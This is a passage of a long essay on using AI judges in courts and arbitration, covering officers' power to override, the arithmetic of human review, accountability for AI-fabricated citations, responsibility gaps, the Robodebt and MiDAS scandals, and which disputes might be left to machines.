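The English *Case of the Marshalsea* (1612) gives the bailiff less protection. The judges held that an officer is protected if the court makes a mistake within its jurisdiction, but can be sued if the court has no jurisdiction. They called proceedings without jurisdiction *coram non judice*, "not before a judge". They had in mind cases brought in the wrong court, but a tenant's lawyer could use the phrase against an AI judge that no statute had authorised. The later rule about orders valid on their face would probably still protect a bailiff who could not tell that the court lacked jurisdiction. It would not help the tenant, who would already have been evicted.

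Officers who enforce court orders sometimes see what the court missed. In October 2008, during the American foreclosure crisis, Tom Dart, the elected sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, announced that his deputies would stop evicting people from foreclosed properties. The deputies kept finding tenants who had paid their rent and didn't know their landlord had defaulted on the mortgage. Lenders were supposed to find out who lived in a building before seeking an eviction, but Dart said they often hadn't. Bankers accused him of vigilantism, and he risked being held in contempt of court. He resumed evictions later that month, after the county agreed on better safeguards for tenants.

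The judges in those cases would not have found the mistake even by reading every page of the file, because the file was wrong about who lived there. A deputy discovered it when the wrong person answered the door. An AI judge given the same papers would presumably have made the same orders more quickly.

But Dart is not much of a model for other officers. He was elected and had his own mandate, while a court can dismiss its bailiff. He also stopped every foreclosure eviction, including those with nothing wrong with them. And his deputies were acting on something obvious at the door, but a bailiff can't see that a child is halfway through a course of treatment. The tenant would have to tell him, and he would have to decide whether to believe her.

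A more modest power would let the bailiff pause for a day or two and report what he had found. He wouldn't have to judge anything, and a landlord would lose little if the report changed nothing. This power would work only if a human at the court could reconsider the order, because otherwise the report would go back to the machine that had issued it.

### The case against override

Giving officers more power to override the machine can bring back the differences between courtrooms that an AI judge was supposed to remove, and it doesn't always favour the weaker party. When ICE's tool could still recommend release, officers used their discretion mostly to detain people it recommended releasing.

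Judges who depart from risk scores don't reliably improve on them either. In Virginia, judges receive a risk score when sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes, and a low score comes with a recommendation to divert the person from prison. According to figures Hausman quotes, judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores in Virginia reduced reoffending. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend.

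If the only aim is to prevent crime, those judges were making mistakes. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, and the judges were weighing blame as well as the risk that the score measured. A judge who suspends an eviction against the advice of a tool that predicts future arrears may likewise be applying a part of the statute that the tool leaves out. Nobody can call her decision an error without knowing what the tool was predicting and what the law required her to consider.

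Studies that use a narrower test still find that most judges override badly. In a working paper on bail that Nielsen and colleagues cite, Victoria Angelova and co-authors found that only around 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm. The comparison was fair within its limits, because the law there told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. The finding also suggests that "human override" is too broad a category, since a few judges' overrides did good while most judges' did harm. A court might therefore learn more by tracking each reviewer's record than by arguing about reviewers in general.

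*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, reports a different result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court showed the judge a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. Seeing the score didn't noticeably improve decisions about cash bail, but the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, so removing the power to override would have been a mistake there. The trial involved one county and very few judges, so it can't show whether the same is true in New York, let alone for evictions. Still, a court that wants to abolish override because machines predict better should first find out whether its own machine predicts better than its judges.

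### When does review reduce errors?

Suppose an AI judge makes 10,000 rulings a year and 5% of them, or 500, are wrong. A human reviewer reads every ruling. She corrects 100 of the wrong ones (20%), but she also wrongly changes 95 of the 9,500 correct ones (1%). That leaves 495 errors, five fewer than without her review.

To see when review is worth having, let e be the share of the machine's rulings that are wrong, c the share of wrong rulings that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of sound rulings that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors if

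e × c > (1 − e) × s,

which is the same as

c / s > (1 − e) / e.

When 5% of rulings are wrong, there are 19 sound rulings for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong ruling as a sound one. In the example she is 20 times as likely, so she just passes. Whether she is useful depends on the machine as much as on her:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
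|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 890 |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| 2% | 200 | 40 | 98 | 258 |

The same reviewer helps when the machine's error rate is above about 4.8% and does harm when it is lower. In practice, a better machine would probably change her behaviour too. At an error rate of 2%, she would see 49 sound rulings for every wrong one, and automation bias would make her less likely to catch the wrong one. She might also change fewer sound rulings, so it is hard to say what the threshold would then be.

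The calculation also shows why a court might do better to review fewer cases. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 rulings that contain 300 of the 500 errors, perhaps because the tenant objected or the file mentions an illness. If the reviewer reads only those, she corrects 60 errors and spoils seven sound rulings, which leaves 447 errors. She has done a tenth of the reading and reduced the number of errors by far more. This result depends on how the court selects the cases. If it relies on objections, the cases of tenants who don't know they can object will stay among the 9,000 that nobody reads.

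The count so far treats all errors as equally harmful, but wrongly suspending an eviction may cost a landlord several weeks' rent, while a wrongly evicted family may lose its home and have a child's treatment interrupted. Suppose a wrongful suspension counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful eviction as five. If all 100 of the reviewer's corrections stop wrongful evictions and all 95 of her mistakes suspend sound ones, she prevents 500 units of harm and causes 95. If her changes run in the other direction, as most of those by ICE's officers did, her corrections allow sound evictions and her mistakes allow wrongful ones. She then prevents 100 units of harm and causes 475, although the total number of errors is 495 in both cases.

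One response would be to let the reviewer suspend evictions but not order them. That would prevent the worse outcome but would treat the parties unequally. A landlord who had wrongly lost before the machine would need some other way to get a human to review his case.

The count also treats each error as isolated, although a single system repeats its mistakes in every similar case. A reviewer who notices the pattern and can have the system corrected might prevent hundreds of wrongful evictions with one report, whereas fixing one order at a time would leave the fault in place. This favours giving reviewers a way to report faults and requiring someone to answer them, even where, by this count, their individual corrections achieve little.

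Someone also has to know which rulings are wrong before counting them. This is easy enough for fixed rules but not for the proportionality clause. If a reviewer suspends an eviction that the machine ordered, the court may not know whether to count the suspension as a correction or a mistake.

The reviewer will tend to catch false citations and wrong totals more often than omissions, so the 400 errors she misses are unlikely to be a random selection. Unless she opens the attachments herself, the tenant's eviction will probably be one of them.

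## Who answers for a wrong ruling?

Suppose the reviewer has missed the hospital note and the bailiff has evicted the family. If a human judge had made that ruling, the tenant almost certainly couldn't sue her. Many legal systems protect judges from claims for damages over their rulings, because every case has a loser who might sue, and a judge who feared that might favour whichever side was more likely to do it. Those systems hold judges to account in other ways. A judge gives public reasons, a higher court can reverse her, a disciplinary body can reprimand her, and in an extreme case she can lose her job.

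### Reasons, appeal, discipline and removal

The tenant can challenge a human judge's reasons, and those reasons commit the judge to a position in later cases. An AI judge can also give reasons, but they may not describe how it reached the result. With an AI judge, though, the court can check whether the note affected the ruling by rerunning the file without it, which is impossible with a human judge who has already read the note. The court would need to have kept the exact version of the system that made the ruling, and to run it many times because the output varies.

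Appeal carries over best to AI judges, since a higher court can correct an order without finding anyone at fault. But human judges also learn from reversals. A judge who learns that she overlooked a child's treatment will probably open the attachments next time. An AI judge might look up the appeal court's ruling, but a precedent about medical treatment won't help a system that skips attachments. Somebody has to change the system, and the appeal court needs the power to order that change.

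Discipline works on people who have careers to lose. In New York, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct can publicly admonish judges or remove them. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes a bill under which citing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or cases that don't exist, would count as misconduct. The commission would consider how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Michelle Hinchey, hopes to pass it in 2027. Fabricated citations are easy to prove, but the bill wouldn't apply to a judge who signed an order that ignored the hospital note, because she would have cited nothing false. If an AI judge had issued the order alone, the commission would have nobody to admonish or remove.

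An AI judge would be much easier to remove than a human one. The US Senate has removed only eight federal judges since 1789, while a court could switch off an AI judge in an afternoon. That may be harder if the court has let its human judges go and still has thousands of evictions to decide. Switching the AI off would protect the next family, but it wouldn't punish anyone for the wrong ruling. But human judges are hard to remove in order to protect them from governments that dislike their rulings. A justice ministry that could switch off an AI judge at will would have considerable influence over its decisions.

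### A judge accused of letting AI decide

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself in Nevada family proceedings, claimed that an AI was ruling in Judge Mari Parlade's name. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions together as frivolous, on the ground that they lacked a required "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips replied that his motions did include the phrase, but not in capital letters. He inferred that software had missed it and that the judge had never checked.

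That inference is weak, because a hurried human can miss a heading too. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, points out that no fact in the federal decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. Phillips had also brought at least ten federal cases over state court matters, none of them successful, by a magistrate judge's count in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025).

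Phillips's legal argument was more interesting than his evidence. American judges have absolute immunity from damages claims, even for rulings that were mistaken, malicious or beyond their authority. The two exceptions are acts that aren't judicial and acts in "clear absence of all jurisdiction". Phillips relied on both. He argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" is not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates all of her decision-making has no jurisdiction to issue the result.

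Gloria Navarro, the federal district judge, rejected both arguments on 12 August 2026. To decide whether an act is judicial, courts consider whether:

- the act is a normal judicial function;
- the events took place in the judge's chambers;
- the controversy centred on a case pending before the judge;
- the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity.

Navarro held that issuing a ruling is clearly a normal judicial function and that the dispute was about a case before Parlade. Phillips hadn't alleged that anything happened outside Parlade's chambers, and he had offered no legal authority on jurisdiction. Navarro dismissed the case with prejudice, so Phillips can't bring the same claim again.

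Her test concerns the kind of act, not how much thought went into it, so a ruling that nobody thought about still counts as a ruling for the purposes of immunity. The US Supreme Court had already taken a similar approach in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), when it granted immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing and without anyone telling the girl. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, the Australian judges required a mental process before they would call a letter a decision.

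Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may lawfully hand over a ruling this way. Volokh, writing in Reason, notes that litigants can still raise such complaints on appeal or in state disciplinary proceedings. The decision came from one trial court, and the man who lost cited nothing on jurisdiction, so a better-argued case might get a fuller answer.

The case leaves open what would happen if there were no human judge to sue. The tenant might sue the company that built the AI judge, and the company would probably claim immunity because its product does a judge's job. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because her work didn't involve the kind of discretionary judgment that immunity protects. The tenant could argue that the company exercised no such judgment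 in her case either. The usual reason for immunity is also weaker here because fear of a lawsuit can't sway a program in the middle of a case, although it could affect how the company designs the next version.

### The person who signs

When a human does sign an order, American courts have so far treated it as hers, whoever or whatever drafted it. In *Campos v. Munoz*, a man wanted to share custody of a dog called Kyra with his former partner, whose lawyer relied on two court cases that don't exist. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026), one of them came from a blogger's article on Reddit. A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, ruled against the man and told his lawyer to write up the order. His lawyer copied the fake cases into it, and the commissioner signed it.

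The appeal court held that a judge abuses her discretion if she relies in material part on fictional cases. In the opinion, which appears in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, the court said judges must verify citations even in orders the parties draft. The man still lost, because he had forfeited the complaint when his own lawyer wrote the order without checking it or objecting.

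The former partner's lawyer had to pay $5,000. She had insisted that one of the invented cases was real and had supplied more invented details, which she later conceded might have come from AI. The opinion publicly criticized the commissioner but imposed no other penalty on her, and Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* reports that she is now a Superior Court judge. The court held her responsible for the order she signed, but the consequences were much lighter for her than for the lawyers and the man who wanted to see his dog.

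In May 2026 another California panel did reverse a judgment that contained bogus citations. According to *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* (Atkins, 2026), the difference was that somebody had alerted the trial judge to the mistakes beforehand. An appeal is therefore most useful to litigants who notice an error early. The tenant can't object that a summary left out her note if she never sees the summary, and a court that applied the forfeiture rule strictly might find that she forfeited the objection by not raising it.

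In July 2025, federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case, attributed phrases to the law that aren't in it, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which his chambers then posted by mistake. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and accepted that it was his job to make sure the cases in his orders were real.

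In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Neals and Wingate both withdrew their rulings after litigants complained. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Wingate now has every draft reviewed a second time and wants all cited cases printed and attached, while Neals forbids his clerks and interns to draft with AI.

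Wingate's corrected order still cited a case that doesn't exist. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the longer-lasting injunction that followed it and sent the case to a different judge, but imposed no sanction. Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the appeal judges accusing the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of ignoring and manipulating the law. The judges could be sarcastic about the agent because nobody doubted that Wingate had to answer for it.

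### When nobody signs

No person could answer for an AI judge's order. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this kind of problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could know how it would behave and could control it. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that such machines will cause harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

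In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong people. The officer who sent it into battle couldn't control which target it chose. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for deaths like these, so he concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons. The same reasoning would clear the engineers and administrators behind the eviction, and fining the program would be pointless too.

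Critics reply that failing to predict a particular harm is a poor excuse for someone who chose to take the risk. The owner of a dangerous dog doesn't know whom it will bite, but the law can still make him pay. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people's ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with such technology. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), suggest that regulators could limit how often a weapon may fail. A death within that limit might be nobody's fault, just as nobody may be to blame when a soundly built bridge falls in a freak storm.

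The critics are right about compensation, because a legislature could make the state pay for every wrongful eviction without asking who was at fault. They are less convincing about explanation. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish the difficulty of finding someone to blame from that of finding someone who can explain what happened. The tenant could receive a cheque and still never learn why her daughter's treatment didn't count. If a court decides that 5% of evictions may be wrong, a named official should also have to justify that figure to the public.

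In practice, people usually find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a human who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human takes the blame and protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

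A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear case. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that rarely needed her, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

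A judge whom a court hires to approve an AI judge's rulings, one every few minutes, would be a better example of a crumple zone than the clerk and the intern in the federal cases. The clerk and the intern chose to use the tools, and the judges had the power to check their work. The hired judge's name would be the only one on the tenant's order. If the newspapers found out about the daughter, the court could discipline the judge, announce that a human had failed to follow procedure, and leave the system running.

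### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two automated benefit systems give some idea of what happens after a machine makes the same mistake thousands of times. Both produced official demands that people had to pay or contest, though neither was a court or used a language model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's records gave annual totals. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over the year. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then have no work and claim benefits for the next six. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden earnings the whole time she was unemployed.

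The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Before the scheme began, its own lawyers had doubted that averaging income was lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so other people who had received demands were unlikely to hear of it. The government kept raising debts by averaging until November 2019.

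Taxpayers covered most of the cost. The government cancelled the debts, refunded about A$750 million and agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, condemned the scheme in 2023 and criticised former ministers as well as officials. In 2024 the public service's own investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times in total. The public service dismissed none of them, and it couldn't punish those who had already left.

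From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, compared claimants' records with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If claimants didn't reply in time, the system could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

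Michigan stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed its fraud cases. Of about 40,000 that the system had decided alone, 85% were wrong. Staff were involved in roughly 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. The staff probably stopped some false accusations, but a 44% error rate is terrible for a process that labels people as frauds.

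Michigan's victims also waited a long time. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court held that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, and a court gave final approval in 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS started. The state replaced the head of the unemployment agency in 2017, and no official appears to have faced a heavier penalty.

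Neither system fits Matthias's description. Robodebt's error was a simple division that was easy to check, and officials chose to rely on it after lawyers had raised doubts. The people responsible were identifiable, but holding them to account was slow and the penalties were light. An AI judge that learned from data could add a real responsibility gap to these problems. It would also give officials a better excuse, since they could say nobody had known what the system would do.

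### One error in thousands of cases

Suppose two courts each order 4,000 evictions a year and get 200 of them wrong by overlooking an illness in each case. The first court's errors are occasional lapses by many human judges, while the second court's come from a single AI judge that skips attachments. Suppose also that each wronged family has a 1% chance of appealing, independently of the others, and that every appeal succeeds.

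On average, two families appeal in either court. In the first court, those appeals reveal almost nothing about where the other 198 mistakes are. In the second, the chance that at least one family appeals is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and a single appeal could expose the fault behind all 200. So a shared error may be easier to correct once found, provided that the court goes back to the other families. Carney's ruling shows that finding the error helps little if the authorities correct one case and carry on with the rest. The 87% is also too high if the families all lack the same information. For example, they may all stay silent if none of them knows that the system skipped their attachments.

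An audit can find wrong rulings even if nobody complains. The wrong evictions are 5% of the total, so a random sample of 60 files has a roughly 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one. The auditors would have to read the original papers, including attachments, because they would miss the mistake too if they relied on the AI judge's summaries. They should be independent of the supplier and of the officials who bought the system, because neither has much reason to look hard. An audit of the human court would give a similar estimate of the error rate, but there would be no single fault to repair.

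Once an audit or appeal finds a shared fault, the court should reopen every case it might have affected, without waiting for the families to ask. It can do this only if it has recorded which version of the system decided each case. Even then, the court may be unable to give a family its home back, because the landlord may have let the flat to someone else who has done nothing wrong. Many families would receive an apology and money instead.

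The state is the obvious body to pay damages, because it chose the system and can afford them. There is precedent in *Köbler* (2003), where the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state can owe damages when its highest court manifestly breaks EU law. That rule is too narrow to cover most evictions, so a legislature that authorised an AI judge would have to write a broader duty into the statute. The duty should apply without proof that any individual was at fault, because that would be the hardest thing for the tenant to prove.

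State liability would also reduce the pressure to compensate the tenant by ruining a clerk or a reviewing judge. But taxpayers would pay the compensation, and the officials who approved the system may hardly notice the expense. They are more likely to act on a warning if the law requires them to publish the audits and they can lose their jobs for ignoring the warning.

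## Which cases, if any, could be left to an AI judge?

A legislature that agreed to pay for an AI judge's mistakes would still have to choose which cases to give it. The closest existing example is in private arbitration. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in which both sides opt in and argue in writing, without a hearing.

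### A machine drafts and an arbitrator signs

The AI arbitrator first summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The AI then assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) say that people therefore "remain at the core of every decision".

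Two months before the launch, AAA-ICDR (2025) announced that it had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and would extend it to other industries and larger claims in 2026. In an article for Law360 (2025), the arbitration lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler say it was trained on about 1,400 cases. They also report the association's forecast at the launch that savings would start at around 20–25% of the time and 35% of the cost. In his Lehane lecture in August 2026, Vos still said that people would soon find out how popular the system was, and he wasn't sure whether it accepted claims up to $25,000 or $50,000.

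Courts could usefully copy the step in which the parties check the summaries. The tenant in the eviction case would have received a page listing her missed payments and could have replied that it left out the hospital. Without a lawyer, she might not have realised that the omission mattered, and approving the summary wouldn't have told her how much weight the machine gave to each fact. But she would have had a real chance to catch the mistake before the ruling.

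The promised savings are harder to reconcile with careful human review. An arbitrator who reads every document and thinks through every issue mostly saves the time he would have spent writing. For savings much larger than the starting figures, a good part would probably have to come from reading less. Bates and Torres-Fowler expect losing parties to challenge awards by arguing that the arbitrator didn't exercise independent judgment, and it will be hard to prove from a signature whether he did.

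### An arbitrator with no human

Arbitrus.ai omits the signature. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, present it as a machine that automates all of dispute resolution. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, though a footnote instead has it doing a $10,500 job for about half the price. Gandall and McLaren are the chief executive and chief technology officer of Fortuna Arbitration, the company behind it.

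They ran the system on 100 invented scenarios, graded its opinions, and found no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. The grading covered whether opinions were complete and properly sourced, but an opinion can be both and still be wrong. Invented scenarios are also tidier than real files, and the testers had a product to sell. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real disputes, finding no hallucinations in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, since a 3% rate would still produce none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At that rate, a service that decided 10,000 disputes a year would issue about 300 opinions containing invented material.

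Gandall and colleagues compare a contract to a constitution for a very small country, and think formalists should want a predictable machine to interpret it. Kieffaber had earlier imagined a legal system in which people could query a statute to find out whether an act was legal before doing it, and the answer would bind the court afterwards. Gandall and colleagues' product, Arbitrus.ai, doesn't offer this, partly because American courts can set aside an award for an arbitrator's partiality, and advising one side in advance might count as partiality.

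Such a system would suit a fixed rule. But if the tenant had asked in March whether she could lose the flat for missing a month's rent, the answer under the proportionality clause would have depended on how ill her daughter turned out to be in June.

They also predict an "Arbitration State", in which private machine rulings gradually displace the public courts because so much of life now happens on private platforms. They rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes most agreements to arbitrate enforceable. Other countries have stricter rules. French law, for example, allows only a natural person to arbitrate a domestic case.

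### What the judges propose

In a speech reported in *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that parties might agree to have AI decide a particular class of dispute. He also suggested that AI could make first decisions in specialist fields such as planning and welfare, subject to review by a human court. He thought low-value civil disputes were another obvious place to experiment, but that serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter".

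His reason was partly practical. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, he said that people using AI to write claims were already flooding the courts with cases, and that the courts might need AI to cope. But he also warned that as the machine becomes more reliable, the human who checks it may start approving its answers without scrutiny. He feared that in the long run people could become unable to tell whether an answer was wrong.

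Sundaresh Menon, the chief justice of Singapore, would start by separating the steps within a case. In a speech in Brisbane in October, summarised in PR Newswire's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026), he argued that courts need more restraint the closer AI comes to exercising judgment. He found the argument for using AI strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses the material or proposes an outcome, and weakest when it formulates the judge's reasons.

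The two approaches can give opposite answers. Sales might let a machine decide a whole dispute about a faulty kettle, while Menon would presumably want a human to write the reasons even there. In an eviction, Menon would be most comfortable with AI gathering the information, but that is the stage where the hospital note can be left out. He partly anticipates this by warning that a badly designed tool or workflow can make a sound use unsafe. One risk he names, "hidden institutional delegation", describes well a judge deciding from a summary whose omissions she can't see.

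Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, would leave no cases to AI. Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he thinks AI lacks the ability to empathise with people, which he considers essential in a judge. This is a good reason not to let AI apply the proportionality clause, but not to stop it deciding whether a car stood in a bus lane at 8.40.

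### Consent

Two building firms that compare prices and choose an AI arbitrator have little ground for complaining later that it wasn't human. But a landlord could require an AI arbitrator on page 14 of a tenancy agreement, and a tenant who needed a flat near the hospital would sign it. American courts generally enforce such clauses in consumers' standard contracts. A consumer who clicks "I agree" has no say in the terms, although Gandall and colleagues describe private arbitration as letting consumers and businesses customise the law that binds them.

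European human rights law is stricter. Sales pointed out that it lets people waive the right to a fair trial if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely waived her rights, because she could compete professionally only if she accepted her federation's arbitration clause. The arbitration therefore had to meet fair-trial standards. A tenant who accepted a similar clause because they would otherwise have nowhere to live could make much the same argument.

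The timing of the choice matters too. When the tenant signs the tenancy agreement, she doesn't know that her daughter will fall ill, so she can't know what she is giving up. A court could ask both sides to choose after the claim has begun, when they know what the dispute is about.

Even then, how freely the parties consent depends on how good the alternative is. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), Vos predicted that courts will at first use machine decisions only with the parties' agreement, but that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" because the machine is so much quicker and cheaper. For many people, accepting will be sensible. But a government could also bring about that acceptance by letting the wait for a human judge grow to two years. To keep consent meaningful, the court would have to offer a human judge at the same price and within a tolerable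 time.

Only the parties are asked to consent, and no procedure can fix that. The daughter stands to lose the most from the eviction, but nobody will ask for her consent because she isn't a party.

### Small sums and lasting harm

Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay. He thinks the same person would want a human judge if the case threatened their liberty, home or access to their children, or might bankrupt them. His guess draws on discussions he had while reviewing the civil courts ten years earlier, not on a survey. He calls the question a democratic one that judges shouldn't settle, and he expects the public's answer to change over time.

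A simple money limit would misclassify many of these cases. The eviction claim is for 2,400, less than a tenth of the lower figure Vos gave for the AI arbitrator's ceiling, yet the tenant could lose her home. The limit should depend on the consequences of losing, not on the amount claimed.

Small sums can matter a great deal to poor people even when a home isn't at stake. Suppose the tenant gets a £70 parking penalty while taking her daughter to hospital. A richer driver would pay it and forget about it. In England, if she doesn't pay, the council penalty rises by half to £105, and the council can eventually send bailiffs to collect it.

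Small claims can also add up for a party that brings many of them. A landlord who makes 1,000 claims of 500 each has half a million at stake in how the AI judge interprets one clause, and can afford to find out which wording is more likely to win. Each tenant has 500 at stake and will probably never have another case before it.

Whether a ruling's effects can be undone is a better guide to which cases an AI judge could decide than the amount of money at stake. Even payments can be hard to reverse. A small builder who wrongly loses an invoice dispute may go out of business before anyone corrects the mistake, and a winner who has spent the money may be unable to return it. The court could delay enforcement until the time for challenging a ruling has passed, though this would lose some of the time saved by using an AI judge.

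### Fixed rules and hard cases

Parliament has already authorised criminal convictions without a judge in England and Wales. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created an automatic online conviction procedure for certain minor offences that don't carry a prison sentence. An adult facing such a charge can plead guilty on a website. A computer records the conviction and imposes a penalty fixed in advance by the government. The government intended to start with offences including travelling without a train ticket and fishing without a rod licence. If a conviction later appears unjust, a magistrates' court can set it aside. Ministers must bring the procedure into force by regulations, and they appear not to have done so.

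The procedure doesn't need AI, because the guilty plea establishes the facts and the regulations set the penalty, which leaves no judgment to make. The cases that a court can most safely automate are often ones that ordinary software could decide. A language model is useful because it can process untidy files and apply vague words, but there is much less evidence that it does this well enough for a court.

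Even a fully mechanical process can convict an innocent person. A passenger who did nothing wrong may plead guilty online because it is easier than spending a day in court, without realising that she may have to explain the conviction to an employer. The website should show this warning before she enters a plea.

Contested cases are less straightforward because someone has to find the facts before applying the rule. A parking rule may be clear, but the driver may say a branch hid the sign. If the AI judge has only the council's photograph, taken from the other side of the road, it could wrongly conclude that the driver could see the sign and apply the rule on that basis.

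An AI judge could pass difficult cases to a human, but it would have to recognise them first. The models Demir tested often chose an answer when they should have said that none was right. Even a system that is good at reporting uncertainty would have no reason to be unsure about the eviction if it had overlooked the hospital note.

Courts could instead use triggers that don't depend on the machine's confidence. Any file that mentions a child, an illness or a disability could go straight to a human judge. A plain text search would have caught the word "hospital" if the software could read the tenant's handwriting. Some people would learn to mention a doctor to get a human hearing. That would waste some of the judges' time, but it seems tolerable if the alternative is to miss people who really are ill.

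### A second hearing before a human

An AI judge could give quick first rulings in money disputes if the loser had a right to a full rehearing. British construction law already has a similar system. Since 1998, a party to most British construction contracts has been able to take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The loser must usually pay straight away but can then have a court or arbitrator decide the whole dispute afresh. The law accepts a quick and possibly wrong decision because it is provisional.

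The judge at the rehearing should form her own view before seeing the machine's ruling, or the rehearing may become another review. The robot court experiments suggest that the hearing itself would also help people accept the result.

But the court saves less time as more people use this right. Suppose the court has 10,000 cases and a human hearing takes an hour, so judges would need 10,000 hours without the machine. If a tenth of the losing parties asked for a rehearing, the judges would need 1,000 hours, and if 70% asked, 7,000. A court under pressure to save money would be tempted to discourage requests with fees or complicated forms. In 2017, the UK Supreme Court struck down fees for employment tribunals because they kept people from bringing claims. Briggs cites that case in arguing that courts shouldn't raise fees to hold back the new wave of AI-written claims.

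If few people ask for a rehearing, that alone wouldn't show that the AI judge's rulings are good, so the court should also rehear a random sample of cases at its own expense.

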